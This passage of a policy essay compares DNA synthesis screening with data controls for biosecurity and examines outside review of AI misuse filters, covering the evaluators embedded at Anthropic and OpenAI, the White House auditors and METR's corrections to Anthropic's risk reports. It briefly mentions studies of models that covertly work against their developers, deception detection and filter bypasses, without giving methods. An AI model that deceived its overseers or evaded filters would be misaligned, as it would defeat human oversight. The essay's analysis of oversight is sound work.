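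Congress could extend the duty to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 10197. Major American suppliers support legislation for the whole market, partly because careful firms now have to compete with those that skip the checks. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also calls for compulsory records, which would help investigators connect orders that look harmless separately. Like the pending AI bills, both biosecurity bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them, and NTI is already aiming for a merged version early in the next Congress.

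Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory measures in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which will bind suppliers only once the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That incentive is weaker while the rules cover only customers with federal grants.

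Even supporters of screening don't expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, 90% of suppliers recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate buyers still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble. Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

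### What each control asks of a vaccine laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory wants a vaccine against bird flu that will still work after the virus mutates. It plans to measure how hundreds of mutations in a surface protein affect antibody binding, train an AI model on the results, and order DNA for the most promising vaccine designs.

Under the BDL proposal, the laboratory would have to classify the measurements before making them, probably as BDL-3 or BDL-4. It would need approval before anyone else could use the data, and might have to train its model in a secure environment and leave the weights there. A partner in another country could have to go through the same steps before seeing the results. If the approvals took months, the laboratory would lose much of the advantage of using AI.

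DNA screening would be much less demanding. The software might flag the order because the vaccine protein resembles part of a dangerous virus, and the supplier would then confirm that the customer is a real influenza laboratory. An established university should pass this check quickly. A new company with no publications might wait longer, and a laboratory with a benchtop machine would need authorisation for each job. Esvelt expects the American policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work.

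The controls also stop different people. A good screener would catch an order for the published genome of a known virus, but restricting data wouldn't stop a buyer who never uses AI. Screening misses an attacker who steals a sample, takes one from nature or finds a supplier that doesn't check, though the select agent rules cover some of those routes. Data controls could hinder someone designing a new and more dangerous variant before there was anything to order, which matters because a screener may not recognise a sequence that resembles no known hazard.

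Mistakes in screening DNA orders are easier to correct than mistakes in releasing data. When the Microsoft study exposed a weakness in screening, software makers could update their programs and protect later orders, even against designs that people had already made. A dataset released by mistake stays available, as does any open model trained on it. This is a reason to restrict the small amount of BDL-4 data early, before anyone has measured exactly how much it helps a model. For the lower levels, where restrictions would affect many more virologists, universal screening would probably prevent more harm per legitimate project delayed.

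## Outside review of thresholds and safeguards

NIST will check DNA suppliers' screening with test orders, but no American rule in force requires a similar test of the thresholds and filters on AI models. The company that sells a model usually decides for itself whether the model has crossed a threshold, how large a filter's safety margin should be and which researchers may bypass the filter. Strict limits drive away customers, while loose ones could make the company responsible for an attack, so outsiders can't easily predict whether it will be too strict or too lenient.

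In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work within the two companies, and six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. These arrangements give outsiders far more evidence. But most of the work is about whether models escape their developers' control, and very little is about whether the controls on misuse target the right things.

### What a credible review needs

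To make a narrow rule believable, a review has to supply:

- tests that the reviewers choose and run themselves;
- access to the evidence the company relied on;
- published error rates for both harmful requests that got through and legitimate ones that the filter blocked;
- fixed dates for reconsidering where the line falls;
- an appeal for wrongly blocked researchers, decided by someone other than the people who blocked them;
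- somebody with the power to delay a release or change a safeguard after a bad result.

Most elements of outside review were missing in the June dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic chose the outside expert who read the Amazon report, and the export order had no review date. The public heard the favourable opinion of the government's testers at CAISI from Anthropic, without any test results. The government did have the power to act, and used it before anyone had settled how serious the bypass was.

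An outside tester can quickly measure both how often a filter misses misuse and how often it blocks legitimate requests. Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks at least 99% of attempts to use a certain technique. If the tester makes 300 varied attempts and none succeeds, the claim is well supported, because a filter that missed 1% would let at least one through about 95% of the time. To measure false positives, the tester could draw 1,000 legitimate security requests at random. If the filter blocks 300 of them, the true false-positive rate is very probably between 27% and 33%.

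Test results are less reliable for harmful requests than for legitimate ones, because a real attacker may try something the tester didn't think of. Legitimate users mostly aren't trying to defeat the filter, so a sample of their past requests is a fairly good guide to future ones. A company could therefore publish a trustworthy false-positive rate for security researchers or virologists sooner than a trustworthy rate for missed attacks.

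### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic began giving METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

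OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
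- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

None of these tasks involves checking whether a filter on hacking or virology questions blocks the right requests. Anthropic comes closer to having outsiders check this, because it also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture's job includes testing safeguards. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish.

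The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who decides on access | Anthropic, which can decline requests | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
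| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Who controls publication | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, but OpenAI sees the report first, and the agreement bars results on internal-only models |
| Who can stop a release | Anthropic | OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors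 can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it lets the company hold back testimony that no document supports. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but its published terms let it ask assessors to delay publication.

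No assessor can stop a release. At OpenAI, however, the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee will therefore be able to act on the full evidence, although it is part of the organisation under review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

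### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

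The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can still check whether a company follows its own policy, but this is much more useful when the policy is exact than when it sets a threshold such as "significantly help", because the company can adopt almost any reading of that phrase and still comply. Internal safety teams may know more than any outside auditor, but they can't replace an outside review because they work for the company.

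The accord matters most for developers that had no such arrangement. If the January standards require companies to record blocked requests, rejected applications for access and the reasons for each threshold decision, auditors will have records to check. Standards that cover only staffing and reporting lines would give auditors little help in judging where a filter's threshold should be. Because the accord is voluntary, a critical audit report would not by itself oblige a company to do anything. Some bills in Congress would legally require audits, but none has passed.

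### How METR corrected an Anthropic risk report

METR's work on a threshold for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is good evidence of what outside review can achieve. That threshold has no direct connection with weapons or hacking, but Anthropic wrote the rule, gathered the evidence and judged whether it had crossed the threshold, as with its misuse thresholds.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative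 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on the models it expected to build, so METR's review may not have prompted it.

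METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers all causes of the speed-up, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

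With a range that wide, measurement can't show whether a company is above or below two. The outcome then depends on whether doubt counts for or against the company, as it does with a misuse threshold that a company "cannot rule out" having crossed. An outside reviewer can stop the company from describing an unclear result as clear, but can't remove the uncertainty.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers speed up. Midway through the work, the company also dropped a planned check of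 how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

METR had already corrected a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February report, where the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR (2026) judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It released its original review along with a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This lets readers see both the mistake and the correction, which they couldn't do if a company quietly fixed its report before release.

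### A copyright review with a fixed calendar

Companies revise their AI thresholds when they choose, and the European Commission can amend its compute threshold as technology changes. American copyright law, by contrast, requires a review every three years. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who wants to examine the code in a car or a pacemaker may have to break such a lock.

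Congress put a permanent exemption for security testing into the act, but it requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer and has other conditions that many researchers considered too uncertain to rely on. It also created a way to grant temporary exemptions:

1. Anyone may petition for one.
2. Supporters and opponents submit evidence, and the Copyright Office may hold hearings.
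3. The head of that office, the Register of Copyrights, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation.
4. The Librarian of Congress decides, and any exemption lasts until the next review.

Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses or is likely to do so within three years. Security researchers won their exemption gradually.

| Year | Decision on security research |
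|---|---|
| 2006 | Allowed testing of music CDs whose locks created security flaws, after Sony BMG discs had installed a rootkit on customers' computers |
| 2010 | Allowed testing of the locks on PC video games |
| 2015 | Allowed good-faith research on consumer devices, cars, voting machines and implantable medical devices, mostly after a one-year delay |
| 2018 | Extended the exemption to any lawfully acquired device, and dropped the requirement of a "controlled" environment |
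| 2021 | Stopped making the exemption depend on compliance with every other law, though researchers remain liable under those laws |
| 2024 | Renewed the exemption, but refused a new one for research on generative AI |

The early exemptions covered only particular named products and missed similar flaws in everything else. Later reviews replaced the list of products with conditions on the researcher's purpose and on how the work is done. The delay in 2015 gave other agencies time to prepare, and by 2018 the researchers could cite experience under the narrower rule. Since 2018, supporters have also been able to renew an existing exemption through a simpler procedure if nobody raises a serious objection.

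The 2024 petition would have let researchers bypass locks on generative AI models to study bias and share their findings and methods. The Register recommended against it, finding that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service, suspended accounts and limits on the number of requests. A copyright exemption would not have removed these. The Register considered the research important but thought Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

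That reading of the law is reasonable, but it gives no remedy to a virologist or penetration tester whose AI provider closes their account for testing a filter. A similar review for AI safeguards would need authority over the provider's own rules. The copyright exemption lapses unless someone renews it, so researchers have to keep defending their work. A review of AI filters could instead put the burden of proof on the company, so that the part of the safety margin that blocks probably harmless requests would lapse after six months unless the company showed that it still prevented enough harm. A wrongly blocked researcher would still need a much faster individual appeal.

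### Capture and the question of who pays

An evaluator that depends on a company for access has reason to judge it leniently. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR has none of the legal powers that bank supervisors have. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the autumn assessment, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

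METR's funding offers some protection against capture. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and accepts neither money from AI companies nor gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also publicly contradicted Anthropic two weeks before the company's shares began trading, which is hard to reconcile with complete capture. A subtler bias is still possible. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and outsiders cannot know which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

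Accenture's position is weaker because Anthropic pays for its work directly and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. If large developers paid a levy into a common fund that assigned the reviewers, a reviewer's income would no longer depend on a particular client's approval. A legal right of access would do more, because even a donor-funded reviewer can't work if a company denies it access.

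### Secrecy about hazards

Publishing the prompts that get past a biology filter would help attackers. Evaluators and companies can instead give the complete report to a smaller body that can act on it, as Transluce will do, and tell the public how far redactions in the public version affected the conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is not enough, because methods for assessing loss of control are too unsettled for outsiders to rely on a few evaluators' private judgement.

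The argument applies only partly to misuse. Scientists also disagree about how to measure uplift, so they need to see the methods, but the most revealing test results may be dangerous to publish. Evidence on false positives is rarely dangerous to publish. A company can release the share of blocked requests that came from working defenders, with examples stripped of private details, without telling attackers much. The redactions in METR's November assessment did more to protect Anthropic's lead over competitors than to protect the public from attackers. A reviewer should report commercial and security reasons for redactions separately.

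Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

### Too few reviewers, and too little time

The same small organisations keep appearing in these arrangements, and METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the work requires a modest number of people. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so an assessment that size every quarter at each of the six companies in the accord would take about 14 full-time people. That would cover only one subject, and a person who can judge research speed may know little about viruses. Reviewing misuse filters would need different people, such as penetration testers and virologists, who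 are more numerous than specialists in training frontier models. They would still need training in how to test an AI system, but repeatable tests would let a few experts supervise more of the work.

Speed is a harder problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and METR published its summary of tests on Mythos 5.1 12 weeks later. An assessment that takes 11 weeks would barely finish before the next model arrived. For that summary, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the text before METR approved it. A three-year cycle like the copyright review's would be far too slow on its own, because the largest training runs would grow 64-fold between reviews if they kept growing fourfold a year.

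Evaluators who already work inside a company can start before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, since incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Reviewers can also assess a company's filters and vetting every few months, regardless of what it has released, because much of both carries over from one model to the next. If they find a mistake, the company can retrain a filter or admit a rejected researcher while the model stays in use. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its review has to happen before release, even if that causes a delay.
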